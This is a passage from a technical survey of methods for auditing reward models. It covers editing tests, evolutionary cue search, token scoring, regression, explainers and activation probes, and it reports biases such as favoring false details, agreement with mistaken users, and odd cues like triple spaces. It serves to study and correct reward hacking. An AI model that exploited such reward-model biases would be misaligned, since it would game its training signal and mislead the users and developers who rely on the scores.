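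Hedging should raise the score of a wrong answer, but on the multiple-choice mathematics questions the four newer models preferred the hedged version in fewer than 6% of pairs. They also mostly preferred the direct version of an answer whether or not they ranked the right answer first. The clearest exception was AllenAI's model on PlausibleQA, a set of factual questions with believable wrong answers. It preferred the direct version of the correct answer 85% of the time when it ranked that answer first, and 24% of the time when it didn't. A reward model that took its own uncertainty into account would behave this way, so a general bias against hedging is not inevitable.

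The researchers also added a label of low, medium or high confidence to each answer and recorded which label produced the highest score. Ideally, the reward model would favour high confidence on correct answers and low confidence on incorrect ones. The rank correlation between the favoured label and correctness was 0.35 for Skywork-V2 Llama 8B, 0.18 for Skywork-V2 Qwen 8B and almost zero for DeBERTa.

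All of these questions have short, checkable answers, so the tests don't measure how reward models treat hedges in open-ended answers. In an answer about a medical symptom or a legal dispute, a hedge often contains information the reader needs.

### Answer order and agreement with the user

An auditor can edit the prompt as well as the response. Fein and colleagues moved the correct option of a multiple-choice question through positions A to D and measured how much accuracy varied. For DeBERTa, the standard deviation across the four positions was 15 to 28 percentage points, depending on the dataset. For the newer models, it was about 1 to 17 points. Skywork-V2 Llama 8B's accuracy barely changed on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, but varied by almost 8 points on mathematics.

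The effect also appeared without lettered options. When the question listed the answers in an ordinary sentence, moving the correct answer from first to last changed Skywork-V2 Llama 8B's accuracy by 24 points on mathematics and by about 3 points or less on the other three datasets. DeBERTa favoured the last option, while the other models tended to favour the first over the last. Developers rarely train reward models on multiple-choice questions, so the effect may be smaller in ordinary conversations. Still, it shows that a reward model with a high benchmark score can be sensitive to the order of the options, which has no bearing on correctness.

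To test whether reward models favor agreement with the user, the researchers added the sentence "I think the answer is X" to the user's message and kept only the questions that the reward model had answered correctly without it. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the models switched to it between 24% and 63% of the time, when ideally they would never do so.

AllenAI's model preferred the user's answer 99.6% of the time when the user was correct and 58% of the time when the user was mistaken, which suggests that it does favour agreement. DeBERTa's rates were 60% and 63%. It stopped preferring the correct answer in four cases out of ten after the user endorsed it, which a bias towards agreement cannot explain. Even Skywork-V2 Llama 8B did this for 11% of its correct answers. Any extra sentence in the prompt may change the scores, and this may account for some of the apparent sycophancy.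 Adding an irrelevant remark to the user's message would show how much.

The test covers only one form of sycophancy, which is repeating an answer the user suggested. A sycophantic response can instead flatter users, praise their bad writing or accept a false assumption in their question.

### Familiar writing styles

Reward models may also favour text that sounds like a particular language model, perhaps because that model wrote many of the responses in their training data. Fein and colleagues measured how typical a response y is of a language model m by its log-probability per byte of text:

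s_m = log P_m(y | x) / (number of bytes in y)

Plain, predictable text has a high value for every language model, so they subtracted the median value from a panel of other models:

Δs_m = s_m − median of s over the other models

A high Δs_m means the response is more typical of model m than of the other models. The researchers computed Δs_m for ten models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families on 4,800 responses to real users' prompts, and correlated it with each reward model's scores.

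The correlations were weak on average, with a mean size between 0.08 and 0.12 for each reward model. But every reward model had correlations of 0.2 to 0.4, positive or negative, with some of the ten language models. Squaring these larger correlations shows that roughly 4% to 16% of the variation in the ranking of responses is associated with the style.

This evidence is weaker than that from the other tests because nobody edited the responses. If one language model tends to write better answers, a reward model that scores only quality will still give higher scores to responses typical of that language model. A counterfactual test would have one language model restate another's response in its own style while keeping the content, but such a large edit would be hard to limit to style.

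### Where reward models and people disagree

Bharadwaj and colleagues used people's choices as the standard on questions without a checkable answer. They made pairs with the double rewrite for five cues: length, list structure, jargon, flattery and vagueness. They took the questions for the first three from a public chatbot site. For flattery, they generated questions in which the user expresses an opinion on something, such as whether modern art is lazy. For vagueness, they used research questions, where a vague answer is plainly worse.

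Miscalibration here is the share of pairs on which a reward model disagrees with the human majority. It averaged 39.4% across the five cues and exceeded 50% for vagueness and jargon. Some miscalibration is expected, since people also disagree with each other.

A high skew is not a fault in itself, because people may have the same preference. The reward models scored the version with a list higher 89.5% of the time, their most extreme preference, but people mostly preferred it too. The reward models scored the wordier version higher only 60.1% of the time, but their choices differed from people's much more often in that comparison.

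In the same experiment, Bharadwaj and colleagues also tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as judges. The chatbots' judgments differed from people's most on length and vagueness, so J(A) may be unreliable for those cues. If the judge favors vague answers as much as the reward model does, J(A) will be above 0.5 and the cue will not count as a bias. Newer judges may be better, but an auditor should compare any judge's choices with people's on the cue in question before relying on that judge.

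The human test was also limited to single questions in English, so it could not show how flattery builds up over a long conversation.

### Deleting the question and changing the answer

The tests so far add something that should not affect the score, but an auditor can also change something that should affect it. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) did this with mathematics problems in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*. They removed the question, replaced it with a different one, changed its numbers at random, or cut parts of the solution, and measured how much the score changed.

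Unlike the reward models in the other tests, the models in this study were trained on solutions labelled correct or incorrect, and their score estimates the probability that a solution is correct. Some also score each step.

Removing the question changed the scores less than the other edits did. Changing its numbers tended to have a larger effect, especially on school mathematics. The researchers also used the scores for best-of-N selection, with N = 8 solutions from a small Llama model that solves 24.8% of the problems by itself:

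| What the reward model read | Problems solved, whole-solution scorer | Problems solved, step-by-step scorer |
|---|---|---|
| Question and solution | 35.2% | 33.0% |
| Solution only | 32.2% | 31.1% |
| Solution with the wrong question | 24.0% | 23.2% |

Deleting the question left the two reward models with 71% and 77% of the improvement from selection. Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models judge whether a solution is coherent and do not really check it against the problem.

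The deletion test supports the narrower conclusion that these reward models can do most of their ranking from the solution alone, and could therefore miss a coherent solution to a misread problem. A written solution usually repeats the important numbers from the question, so a human teacher could also grade most solutions without seeing the question. When given the wrong question, the models chose no better than chance, so they do use the question when they have it. Changing the numbers in a question normally makes the old solution wrong, so a good reward model should change its score a lot. The study measured only the size of the change and not its direction, so its results can't show whether the change was a justified drop or arbitrary.

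A more direct test is the edit mentioned earlier, which changes a correct final answer to a wrong one, such as 42 to 47. The score should fall, and the auditor can compare other effects with the size of that drop. If a wrong answer lowers the score by one point and extra wordiness lowers it by three, the reward model will often rank a concise wrong solution above a wordy correct one, as in Fein and colleagues' length test.

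The simplest version of this edit changes only the final answer, for example from 42 to 47. A reward model can pass this test by detecting that the answer doesn't match the steps, even if it can't solve the problem. A harder version changes a number early in the solution and carries the mistake through. The wrong solution is then as consistent as the right one, so a reward model that checks only for consistency would fail.

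Wang and colleagues ran a similar test on factual questions, editing the answers to include false details. Skywork-V2 Llama 8B scored the edited answers higher, despite its high accuracy on RewardBench 2. Many of the original answers were short admissions that the assistant could not confirm the event, so the reward model may have been favouring a specific answer over an unhelpful one, even though the specific answer misled the user.

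### What an edit leaves open about the mechanism

Editing tests provide little evidence about how the network produces the dependence they measure. The newer models could be penalizing wordy solutions for their token count, for repetition, or because each extra step is another chance to be wrong. An auditor could narrow the possibilities by lengthening a solution with repeated sentences, correct extra steps or blank space, and comparing the penalties. But the scores would look the same whether the network detected all three through one internal feature or three separate ones.

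An auditor may also mislabel a cue even when the measured effect is real. Wang and colleagues first found that the reward model favoured an unsourced quotation from an official, then found that it favoured false details in general. The quotation was probably one instance of a wider preference for specific-sounding claims. Likewise, Fein and colleagues used a single hedging phrase, so their result could reflect a penalty on expressed uncertainty or on the words "I'm not entirely sure".

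These differences matter when developers try to fix the fault. A correction aimed at one phrase will do little if the network responds to uncertainty in general. Faults that look alike in the scores can also respond differently to the same fix. Fein and colleagues used one method to reduce the effects of length and hedging, but it could not reliably reduce agreement with mistaken users while preserving agreement with correct ones. There was no sign in the scores that agreement would be harder to fix.

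## Searching for heuristics nobody suspected

Researchers can only use an editing test on a cue they already suspect. Length, hedging and flattery are easy to suspect because people notice them in chatbots, but a reward model may also favour cues that nobody would think to test. To look for these, researchers have had a language model propose and refine candidates, scored every possible one-word answer, and related scores or human choices to many features at once.

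### Evolving a list of candidate cues

Wang and colleagues automated both guessing cues and testing them. They wrote 20 topics, such as interpreting a dream or debugging Python code, and had language models turn each one into a varied set of user prompts. They then searched for cues in each topic separately.

Six open language models, with one to 72 billion parameters, answer the prompts, and the reward model scores the answers. Another language model then reads several answers to the same prompt and proposes features that might explain their ranking. Wang and colleagues reverse the scores before showing them to this second model, so the highest-scoring answers appear to be the worst, and ask it what the apparently low-scoring answers have in common. This steers it towards proposing undesirable features. The instructions do not mention reward models, because the model might then repeat biases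 described in its training data.

Merging similar proposals leaves 64 cues per topic, which then go through five rounds of selection:

1. A rewriter adds each cue to answers to a batch of 16 or 32 prompts, and the reward model's scores give the bias strength R(A), the average change in score.
2. The search drops up to 40% of the cues, starting with the lowest R(A).
3. Claude Sonnet 4.5 compares the two versions for the remaining cues, which gives the judge win rate J(A). The search drops up to 30% of these cues, starting with the highest J(A).
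4. The search keeps the 16 cues (10 in the last round) closest to the Pareto frontier, which consists of the cues that no other candidate beats on both measures at once.
5. A language model writes four variations of each survivor for the next round.

The researchers tested the remaining cues on new prompts, using three rewriters instead of one and statistically correcting for the number of cues tested. They then removed duplicates and harmless cues by hand. For Skywork-V2 Llama 8B, this left 17 candidates from 7 of the 20 topics. On a third set of prompts, 10 of the 17 passed a stricter test, which required significant evidence with at least two rewriters that the reward model favoured the cue and the judge did not.

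The 17 candidates include ending a Python answer with "Hope this helps!", claiming to have run a search about an event that never happened, and refusing an unethical request but then describing the mistakes that get people caught. Others are less clearly faults, such as adding a short checklist for reporting the behaviour to the police. In many of the published pairs, the original answer is a one-line refusal, so several candidates may reflect a single preference for saying more than "I can't help with that".

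The strangest candidate, three spaces between words, grew out of a typo in one of the sampled answers about politics:

| Round | Cue | R(A) | J(A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Minor spelling or typographical errors | −0.40 | 0.06 |
| 1 | Repeated or doubled words | −0.76 | 0.00 |
| 2 | Wider gaps between words | +0.91 | 0.22 |
| 3 | Three spaces instead of one | +0.41 | 0.03 |

The first two cues lowered the score, but the search probably kept them because their judge win rates were close to zero, which put them near the frontier. A search that kept only cues with a positive effect would have dropped this line of cues at the start. When Wang and colleagues tried triple spaces on the other topics, the reward model favoured them on most of the topics that call for plain conversational text.

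Extra spaces have no value to readers, so a preference for them is an unusually clear case of a shallow heuristic. It may still do little harm, because language models rarely write triple spaces and the penalty for moving away from the starting model discourages a policy from using them.

The preference for false details, worth 2.52 points in the editing test described earlier, is more worrying. The search had found only the invented quotation, and Wang and colleagues wrote the broader cue of false details by hand. So the search's descriptions are starting points, and a person still has to work out what the reward model is responding to.

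### Whether the evolution helps

To test whether the repeated rounds helped, Wang and colleagues compared the five-round search with a three-round version and with a flat search that tests all its candidates once. Each version tested 320 cues per topic. The five-round search did best on a measure that adds up the bias strengths and discounts near-duplicates, and the flat search did worst. However, the researchers ran each version only once, and only six topics produced any cues that passed.

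Two searches that test the same number of candidates can also use different amounts of compute. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, studied similar searches for computer programs, where an evolved candidate used about six times as many tokens as a fresh one. With equal tokens, evolution beat independent sampling by 5% or less in 12 of 15 comparisons. This matters less for reward models, because most of the compute goes to judging the cues, not proposing them. Under the published settings, the five-round search tests at most about 11,300 combinations of cue and prompt, compared with 10,200 for the flat search. A bigger weakness is that each version of the search was run only once.

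The researchers also planted biases to see whether the proposer would notice them. They used the same model as both reward model and judge. Whenever a response contained a certain cue, such as an opening "Sure" or a bulleted list, they raised its score in one role and lowered it in the other, then added random noise to both scores. The proposer often named the right cue even when the noise was large enough to hide the bias. This suggests that the proposer partly lists whatever features stand out in the responses, whether or not they predict the score.

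Detection depended much more on how common the cue was. It worked best when many of the sampled responses had the cue and many lacked it. If no response contains a cue, the search can only add it later as a variation of another cue, as it did with triple spaces. The check covered only the proposal step, with ten trials per setting, so it doesn't show how many planted biases the full search would find.

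### Scoring every token

In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) scored every token in a reward model's vocabulary as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" This meant scoring about 128,000 answers for a model based on Llama 3 and 256,000 for one based on Gemma 2, including word fragments, emoji and bits of code. They did this for ten open reward models and sorted the results. The search needs no proposals, rewriter or judge, and it covers every single-token answer to this one question.

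Two reward models from the same developer gave quite different results:

| Base model | Among the highest-scoring tokens | Among the lowest-scoring tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 (2B) | "LOVE", "felicity", "sonder", "Wonder" | words for rape and murder, "Hitler", slurs |
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | "freedom", "LOVE", "LIFE", "CONNECTION" | ".assertFalse", "homosexuals", "jihadists", other code fragments |

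Fragments of code reasonably score low because they are bad answers to the question. But the Llama-based model gave "homosexuals" the second-lowest score in its vocabulary, below thousands of meaningless fragments. Christian and colleagues suspect that names of minority groups appear mostly in the unsafe or rejected responses in the training data, and that the reward model therefore learned to penalise the words themselves.

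The human comparison came from EloEverything, a website where 12,515 users had made 1.8 million choices between pairs of things, people and concepts from Wikipedia. The reward models scored the same items as answers to a similar question. Out of more than 7,000 items, "Black people" ranked about 200th in the users' choices and about 6,600th, on average, in the reward models' scores. The site's users are not a representative sample and they also saw pictures, so a moderate gap would mean little, but one this large is hard to dismiss.

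The reward models also disagreed with each other. The average rank correlation was 0.55 between two reward models and 0.29 between a reward model and people. Ignoring ties, two reward models ordered a random pair of items the same way about 78% of the time, while a reward model and people did so about 65% of the time. In later work, Christian and colleagues used the same search to link differences in reward models' values to their base models.

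After the change from "greatest" to "worst" in the question, many tokens scored low on both versions, and a few scored high on both, including "sonder", "depends" and "impossible". If the scores reflected the question's meaning, the ranking should have roughly reversed. A noncommittal answer can be defensible for either question, but the result suggests that some words score well whatever the user asks.

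Christian and colleagues also report that common words score higher than rare ones, which they compare to people's tendency to like what is familiar, but the evidence is mixed. Positive words tend to be common, and when they controlled for how positive each word was, the effect remained significant in eight of the ten models for the "worst" question but in only two for a question about the "best" thing.

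The main limitation is that users rarely want one-word answers. A single word has no length, structure or argument, so the search can't reveal a preference for hedges or false details. Searching every longer answer is impractical, because a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens allows about 66 billion two-token answers. For longer answers, the researchers instead used an algorithm that repeatedly swaps tokens, guided by the gradient of the score. On the small Gemma-based model, it found answers of two or three tokens that scored more than four points above the best single token. These answers contained asterisks of the kind used to mark bold type, a cue that would not have appeared in a list of words. Unlike the exhaustive search, this algorithm may miss the best answer, and it needs access to the model's gradients.

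### Regressing scores on many features

Regression can measure many features at once on ordinary responses, without editing any of them. Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, divided features into targets, which developers want the reward model to learn, and spoilers, which it may learn by accident. Their targets were helpfulness and harmlessness. The 17 spoilers included eloquence and positive sentiment. GPT-4 Turbo labelled each response in Anthropic's dataset of 160,800 preference pairs for all 19 features, and the researchers fitted

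r(x, y) = α_x + β₁f₁ + β₂f₂ + … + error

Each f is 1 if the response has the feature and 0 if it doesn't. The constant α_x accounts for whatever the two responses to a prompt have in common. The coefficient β, which Revel and colleagues call the feature's imprint, estimates how many points the feature adds when the other labelled features stay the same.

They compared OpenAssistant's DeBERTa model with an earlier version not trained on this dataset. Training raised the imprint of harmlessness from −0.85 to 2.09 and lowered that of eloquence from 1.40 to 0.81. The reward model therefore learned what the developers intended, but eloquence still raised a response's score almost 40% as much as harmlessness did.

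These coefficients are correlations. If eloquent responses are also more accurate, and accuracy is not among the labels, the analysis attributes accuracy's effect to eloquence. To address this, the 2024 preprint of *SEAL* includes an editing test, in which a small language model changed the tone of 1% of the pairs. When the chosen response became less positive or the rejected one more positive, the odds that the reward model's ranking would turn from right to wrong rose by 12–13%, a real but modest effect. The researchers acknowledge that they had no systematic way to find spoilers, so SEAL can reveal an unexpected effect of a listed feature but cannot identify features missing from the list.

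Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, learn the features from the data. They convert both responses in a pair into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, and subtract one from the other. A sparse autoencoder, a network that expresses such a list as a sum of a few learned features, represents each difference with about four of 32 features. A language model reads five pairs where a feature is strong and describes the feature. A second language model applies that description to 300 new pairs, and the researchers discard the feature if the results don't match its measured strength. A regression then estimates how each remaining feature affects the chance that people choose a response, with the difference in length held fixed.

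Across seven datasets, this method revealed preferences that few auditors would have listed. In one dataset, emphasising sustainability lowered a response's win rate by 34 percentage points. On LMArena, a public site where users vote between chatbot answers, Markdown formatting raised the win rate by 19 points and refusing a request lowered it by 31. People sometimes explained their choices in writing, and 60% of these explanations matched at least one of the pair's active features, compared with 33% for randomly picked inactive ones. The method also outperformed *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024), an earlier approach that summarises preference data as written principles.

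These results describe human choices, so they show what a reward model could learn from the data. An auditor could run the same analysis on the reward model's own choices to see which features its scores follow. Movva and colleagues say their findings are correlations, and the auditor's would be too, so an editing test would have to confirm them. The embeddings probably don't capture whether an answer is correct, so the researchers left out mathematics and coding questions.

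### Training a model to explain scores

Once Wang and colleagues' search has produced a list of cues, it discards what it found about how the one reward model scores responses. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the results of editing tests to train a language model that explains scores. Given two responses to a prompt, the explainer proposes features that might account for the difference in their scores. A rewriter adds each feature to the lower-scoring response and removes it from the higher-scoring one. The explanation passes if adding the feature raises the score and removing it lowers the score. Direct preference optimisation then trains the explainer to prefer passing explanations to failing ones.

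One example is the question "Why can cattle fly?", where the proposed feature was answering directly before giving context. Adding "No—cattle cannot fly" to the start of a confused answer raised its score from 0.30 to 3.03. Moving the direct answer to the end of a good response lowered its score from 7.06 to 5.75. The explanation passed the test, but answering directly first is a good quality in an answer, so a feature can pass without being a bias.

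On one Llama-based reward model, the best explainer's proposals passed in both directions 48% of the time, compared with 36% for GPT-4o and 21% for an older method that chooses from a fixed list of attributes. More than half of the trained explainer's proposals failed. A pass is also weaker evidence than an average over hundreds of responses, because a single pair of edits can change the score for unrelated reasons.

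From just 50 pairs scored by another reward model, RM-Mistral-7B, He and colleagues identified six suspected biases:

- padding an answer with repetition;
- polished, expert-sounding language;
- repeating the user's details back to them;
- adding uses or topics beyond the question;
- assertive wording;
- precise statements of uncertainty.

The last two are nearly opposites, so the reward model may favour sounding precise or authoritative more than it favours either one. The list is also less new than it seems, because the explainer's training data included two collections of known reward model faults, one of them from Bharadwaj and colleagues' work on length, jargon and flattery. A language model then picked out the features that seemed unrelated to quality, and nobody separately tested whether people object to them.

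### Cost, recall and false alarms

| Method | Main cost | Cues it can miss | Main source of false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary search (Wang and colleagues) | Thousands of judge comparisons per topic | Cues absent from the samples, or that need large edits | Side effects of rewriting |
| Token search (Christian and colleagues) | Up to 256,000 very short answers per question | Anything that takes more than a word | Unnatural answers that a policy would never write |
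| Regression on labels (Revel and colleagues) | A language model labels 321,600 responses | Anything not on the list | Unlabelled features that accompany a labelled one |
| Learned features (Movva and colleagues) | Embeddings and 32 descriptions per dataset | Correctness and rare differences | Correlated features, inexact descriptions |
| Trained explainer (He and colleagues) | Labels, edits and training, then one pass per pair | Cues that don't separate the pairs it sees | Single edits with unrelated effects |

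Nobody can calculate recall, the share of a reward model's biases that a method finds, because nobody has a complete list of those biases. There is only partial evidence. Movva and colleagues' features achieved 67% of a full reward model's improvement over guessing, so they miss about a third of the predictable part of people's choices. Wang and colleagues found no biases in 13 of their 20 topics, and argue that they probably missed no obvious and widespread ones. But their search could not have found some of the best-known biases, such as length, because they discouraged proposals that need major changes to a response and told the rewriter to keep its length similar.

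False alarms are easier to control. Among 320 useless cues, about 16 would pass a single test at the usual 5% level by luck, which is why Wang and colleagues needed new prompts and a correction for multiple tests. Seven of their 17 candidates failed the final test, though some of these may have real but small effects, since the test was strict. It makes sense for an auditor with a limited budget to use a cheap method such as regression to find candidate cues, then spend the money on editing tests of the most suspicious ones.

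### When the judge shares the bias

The evolutionary search reports a cue only if the judge opposes it, so it misses any bias that the judge shares. Wang and colleagues reviewed the surviving cues by hand, which can remove false alarms but not recover cues that the judge eliminated. They expect any capable judge to give similar results but did not test this.

There is good reason to expect shared biases here. Language models supplied most of the labels for Skywork-V2's training data, so the reward model may have learned preferences that the judge has too. The *SEAL* data show how hard such agreement is to interpret. Revel and colleagues sorted the pairs by whether the reward model agreed with the human choice before and after training on them. They then checked how often GPT-4 Turbo's labels agreed with that choice, where the labels favoured one response:

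| Reward model's ranking, before → after training | Share of pairs | GPT-4 Turbo agrees with the human choice |
|---|---|---|
| Right → right | 48% | 86% |
| Wrong → right | 26% | 74% |
| Right → wrong | 8% | 47% |
| Wrong → wrong | 18% | 34% |

Where the reward model persistently disagreed with people, GPT-4 Turbo usually did too. The human labels may have been wrong and both models may have preferred the better response, or both models may misjudge helpfulness in the same way. Their agreement can't show which explanation is right, and the preprint warns of circularity when one language model assesses another.

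Wang and colleagues' two most striking findings hardly depend on the judge. Triple spaces plainly don't improve an answer, and specific details about an event that never happened are false whatever a judge prefers. The greater risk is that the judge wrongly keeps some cues off the final list. An auditor can estimate how many by sampling cues with a high R(A) that the judge did not oppose and having people compare the edited pairs. Using judges from several developers may also help, although they could share biases if their training data was similar.

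Using people instead of a judge only partly solves the problem. LMArena's voters tended to vote against refusals, often in favour of toxic content, so an auditor who used their choices as the standard would count that preference as correct. When Movva and colleagues relabelled the harmful examples, training on the corrected data raised the safety score on RewardBench 2 by 37% without lowering overall performance.

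## Reading what a reward model represents with probes

Editing tests and automatic searches can show that a cue changes a reward model's score, but not what the network computes to produce that score. If the model's weights are public, an auditor can also fit probes to its activations to see which properties the activations represent.

### Building a probe

Fein and colleagues built probes from the same kinds of pairs as in their editing tests, such as correct mathematics solutions with wordier versions and direct answers with hedged ones. The researchers ran every response through the reward model, recorded one activation for each, and averaged the activations with the property (μ₊) and those without it (μ₋). The probe is the direction from one average to the other:

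v = (μ₊ − μ₋) / ‖μ₊ − μ₋‖

The double bars stand for the length of a vector, so v has length one. Fein and colleagues chose this difference-of-means probe because it had detected concepts better than other methods on the AxBench benchmark.

Suppose activations had only two entries. Two wordy responses produce (3, 5) and (5, 5), and two concise ones produce (0, 1) and (2, 1). The averages are (4, 5) and (1, 1). Their difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so v = (0.6, 0.8). The probe's reading of an activation is its dot product with v. The two averages have readings of 6.4 and 1.4, with a midpoint of 3.9. A new response with activation (2, 4) has a reading of 4.4, which is above the midpoint, so the probe classifies it as wordy.

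A probe must be tested on responses that weren't used to fit it. Logistic regression, another common type of probe, learns whatever weights best separate the two groups. With 4,096 numbers per activation, it can perfectly separate almost any 4,000 examples, even with random labels. As a precaution, *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) compresses each activation to 16 numbers before fitting the probe, then tests it on data left out of both steps. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) also keeps all the activations from one question on the same side of the split between training and test data. For a reward model, both versions of a response should be on the same side, because otherwise the probe can do well by recognising the question.

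Fein and colleagues read the activation that the reward head uses, which is taken after the last layer at the last token of the response. The last layer also tends to give the most accurate probes. *Probing Preference Representations* (Huo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared layers 4, 12, 24 and 32 of a Llama-based reward model on six properties, and the last layer did best.

### The reward head as an axis

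An auditor can also read activations along a direction that training has already supplied, the reward head's weight vector w. The idea comes from the logit lens, which applies a language model's vocabulary output layer to its intermediate activations. As *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) describes, those activations already resemble predictions of the next token. Nadaf's software library, reward-lens, does the same with w. For a preference pair, it computes the gap after each layer ℓ:

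gap(ℓ) = w · (h_chosen(ℓ) − h_rejected(ℓ))

Nadaf then finds the first layer where the gap reaches half its final value and expresses that layer's position as a fraction of the network's depth. The data were 200 pairs each for helpfulness, safety and correctness, and 95 for verbosity, all from the first RewardBench.

| Type of pair | Skywork v0.2, depth at half the final gap | ArmoRM, depth at half the final gap |
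|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.90 | 0.73 |
| Safety | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| Correctness | 0.91 | 0.64 |
| Verbosity | 0.93 | 0.68 |

In Skywork v0.2, half of the gap appears only in about the last tenth of the network, whatever the pairs are about. Nadaf takes this as a sign of a single preference mechanism near the output. But the lens detects a preference only once it lies along w. An earlier layer could have computed which response is better and stored the result in another direction, which later layers rotate onto w. Other methods find preferences earlier in related networks. For example, *Alignment is Localized* (2025) traced the effect of preference training in a 16-layer language model, not a reward model, to a single middle layer.

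ArmoRM's depths vary much more from pair to pair, which Nadaf attributes to its 19 separate objectives. A simpler possible reason is that when the final gap is close to zero, small fluctuations in early layers can reach half of it. The final gaps were smallest for correctness, where the depth was lowest and most variable. The lens also does not account for how ArmoRM weights its objectives for each prompt.

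### Splitting the score among components

Nadaf also split the gap in each pair into contributions from the attention and feed-forward steps, and ranked the steps by contribution. In Skywork v0.2, the last feed-forward step was among the ten largest contributors in at least 198 of 200 pairs for each of helpfulness, safety and correctness. The last three feed-forward steps dominated the rankings overall. In the pair described earlier, where the last one contributed 5.6 points, the two before it contributed 1.9 and 0.9. In ArmoRM, the last feed-forward step ranked high almost as consistently, but the steps below it varied more.

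These rankings come from the same numbers as the lens, so they are not independent evidence that preferences form late. For example, if the gap in a four-layer network is 0.5, 1, 2 and 6 after successive layers, it first passes half its final value in the last layer. Each layer's contribution is the amount it changes the gap. The contributions are therefore 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 4, so the last layer must also contribute the most.

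Late steps might also have large contributions because they add larger vectors. An auditor could check this by repeating the calculation with random directions in place of w. If the same steps still rank highest, the ranking describes the network in general and not how it judges responses. Nadaf's swapping experiment also showed that a step can contribute a lot without being important to the score.

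### The agreement and verbosity directions

Nadaf also built difference-of-means directions for six concepts and compared each with w. The measure is the cosine, w·v / ‖w‖, which is 1 if the two point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. Nadaf then added multiples of each direction to the activation, from −2 to 2, and measured how much the score changed per unit. The results for Skywork v0.2 were:

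| Direction | Cosine with w | Score change per unit added | Score change divided by cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 0.340 | 1.002 | 2.95 |
| Verbosity | 0.323 | 0.911 | 2.82 |
| Helpfulness | 0.290 | 0.847 | 2.92 |
| Formality | 0.287 | 0.825 | 2.87 |
| Confidence | 0.261 | 0.766 | 2.93 |
| Hedging | 0.245 | 0.711 | 2.90 |

The score rose in an almost perfectly straight line, which Nadaf calls a strong sign that the model represents agreement as a linear direction. Whether this is a discovery depends on the layer. By default, the library extracts and adds directions at the final layer, where nothing remains but a rescaling and the reward head. Ignoring the rescaling,

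r(h + αv) − r(h) = α w·v

This is a straight line for any direction, including a random one. Its slope is the cosine multiplied by the length of w, so dividing each slope by its cosine should give about the same number. The results in the last column are about the same, which strongly suggests that Nadaf used the default layer and that the straight lines follow from arithmetic. A straight line would be more informative if the direction were added at an earlier layer, because the later layers could then bend the line or cancel the effect.

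The cosines have a similar limitation. At the final layer, w·(μ₊ − μ₋) is the average score of the examples with the property minus the average score of those without it. In the two-entry example, the averages differ by (3, 4), so if w = (2, −1), the wordy responses score 6 − 4 = 2 points more on average. A positive cosine for agreement therefore means the examples showing agreement scored higher on average than their counterparts. An editing test on the same examples would give the same result and be just as vulnerable to other differences between the two versions.

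The results show signs of such differences. Confidence and hedging are near opposites, so one would expect their directions to have opposite signs, but both align positively with w. Perhaps the examples showing each property were also fuller or better written. Nadaf's behavioural tests also suggest a problem of this kind, although they used only two or three pairs per cue. Skywork v0.2 penalised longer answers and sycophantic ones in those tests, even though the verbosity and agreement directions had the two highest cosines with w. Nadaf suggests that the model rewards agreement on substance but not flattery, which is possible but doesn't explain the verbosity result. A shared difference between the examples would explain both results.

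### Probing six qualities

Huo, Wang and colleagues used probes to compare reward models on a larger scale. Their benchmark, MRMBench, covers harmlessness, helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. For each quality, they froze the reward model, trained a linear classifier on its final activations for roughly 10,000 to 15,000 labelled responses, and tested the classifier on about 1,000 more. The easier version of the benchmark has two labels per quality, such as "helpful" and "unhelpful", and the harder version has three.

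On the easier version, Skywork v0.2 averages 79.2%, compared with 75.2% for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the base model it came from. Huo and colleagues conclude from such comparisons that training on preferences makes these qualities easier to read. The individual scores support a narrower conclusion:

| Quality | RM-Gemma-2B (a small reward model) | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Skywork v0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
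| Harmlessness | 54.5% | 80.4% | 89.0% |
| Helpfulness | 71.7% | 66.3% | 70.8% |
| Correctness | 74.5% | 69.4% | 72.7% |
| Coherence | 72.5% | 67.0% | 70.1% |
| Complexity | 90.9% | 89.1% | 90.8% |
| Verbosity | 82.2% | 79.1% | 81.9% |

The small Gemma-based model beats Skywork v0.2 on every task except harmlessness, but its probe probably uses no information from the activations. Another small reward model, built on a different base model, scores within 0.2 points of it on all six tasks, which would be expected if both probes almost always predicted the most common label. If so, a probe can score 82.2% on verbosity by predicting "succinct" every time.

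Only the harmlessness result clearly shows that Skywork v0.2 represents the quality being probed and that preference training made it easier to read, but the other results don't show that the information is missing. In the helpfulness data, 58% of training responses are labeled "helpful", compared with what seems to be about 72% of test responses. A probe that learned the training proportions would answer "unhelpful" too often and lose accuracy on the test, even if it could tell helpful responses from unhelpful ones fairly well. Measuring accuracy separately for each label and averaging the two would fix this, because always giving the same answer would then score 50%.

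Huo and colleagues also report that a reward model's benchmark score predicts how well a policy trained with that model performs. They trained ten reward models from two Llama models on 50,000 to 400,000 pairs, then trained a policy with each using PPO. The correlation between the policies' win rates and the reward models' average probe accuracy was 0.89, compared with 0.34 for the first RewardBench. But the ten models differed mainly in size and amount of training data. Any measure that improves with more data would correlate with win rate in this group, so the result may not hold for reward models from different developers.

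### Using distance as a measure of confidence

The same researchers used activations to decide when to trust a score. For each quality, they grouped labelled responses into clusters. During PPO training, they measured the distance from each new response's activation to the nearest cluster centre and ignored the response if the distance was above a threshold.

The resulting policy had a win rate of 62.5%, compared with 57.3% for ordinary PPO. Discarding the same number of responses at random gave 54.3%, so the gain came from which responses the method removed. With the strictest threshold, the method removed nearly half of the responses and lost much of the gain.

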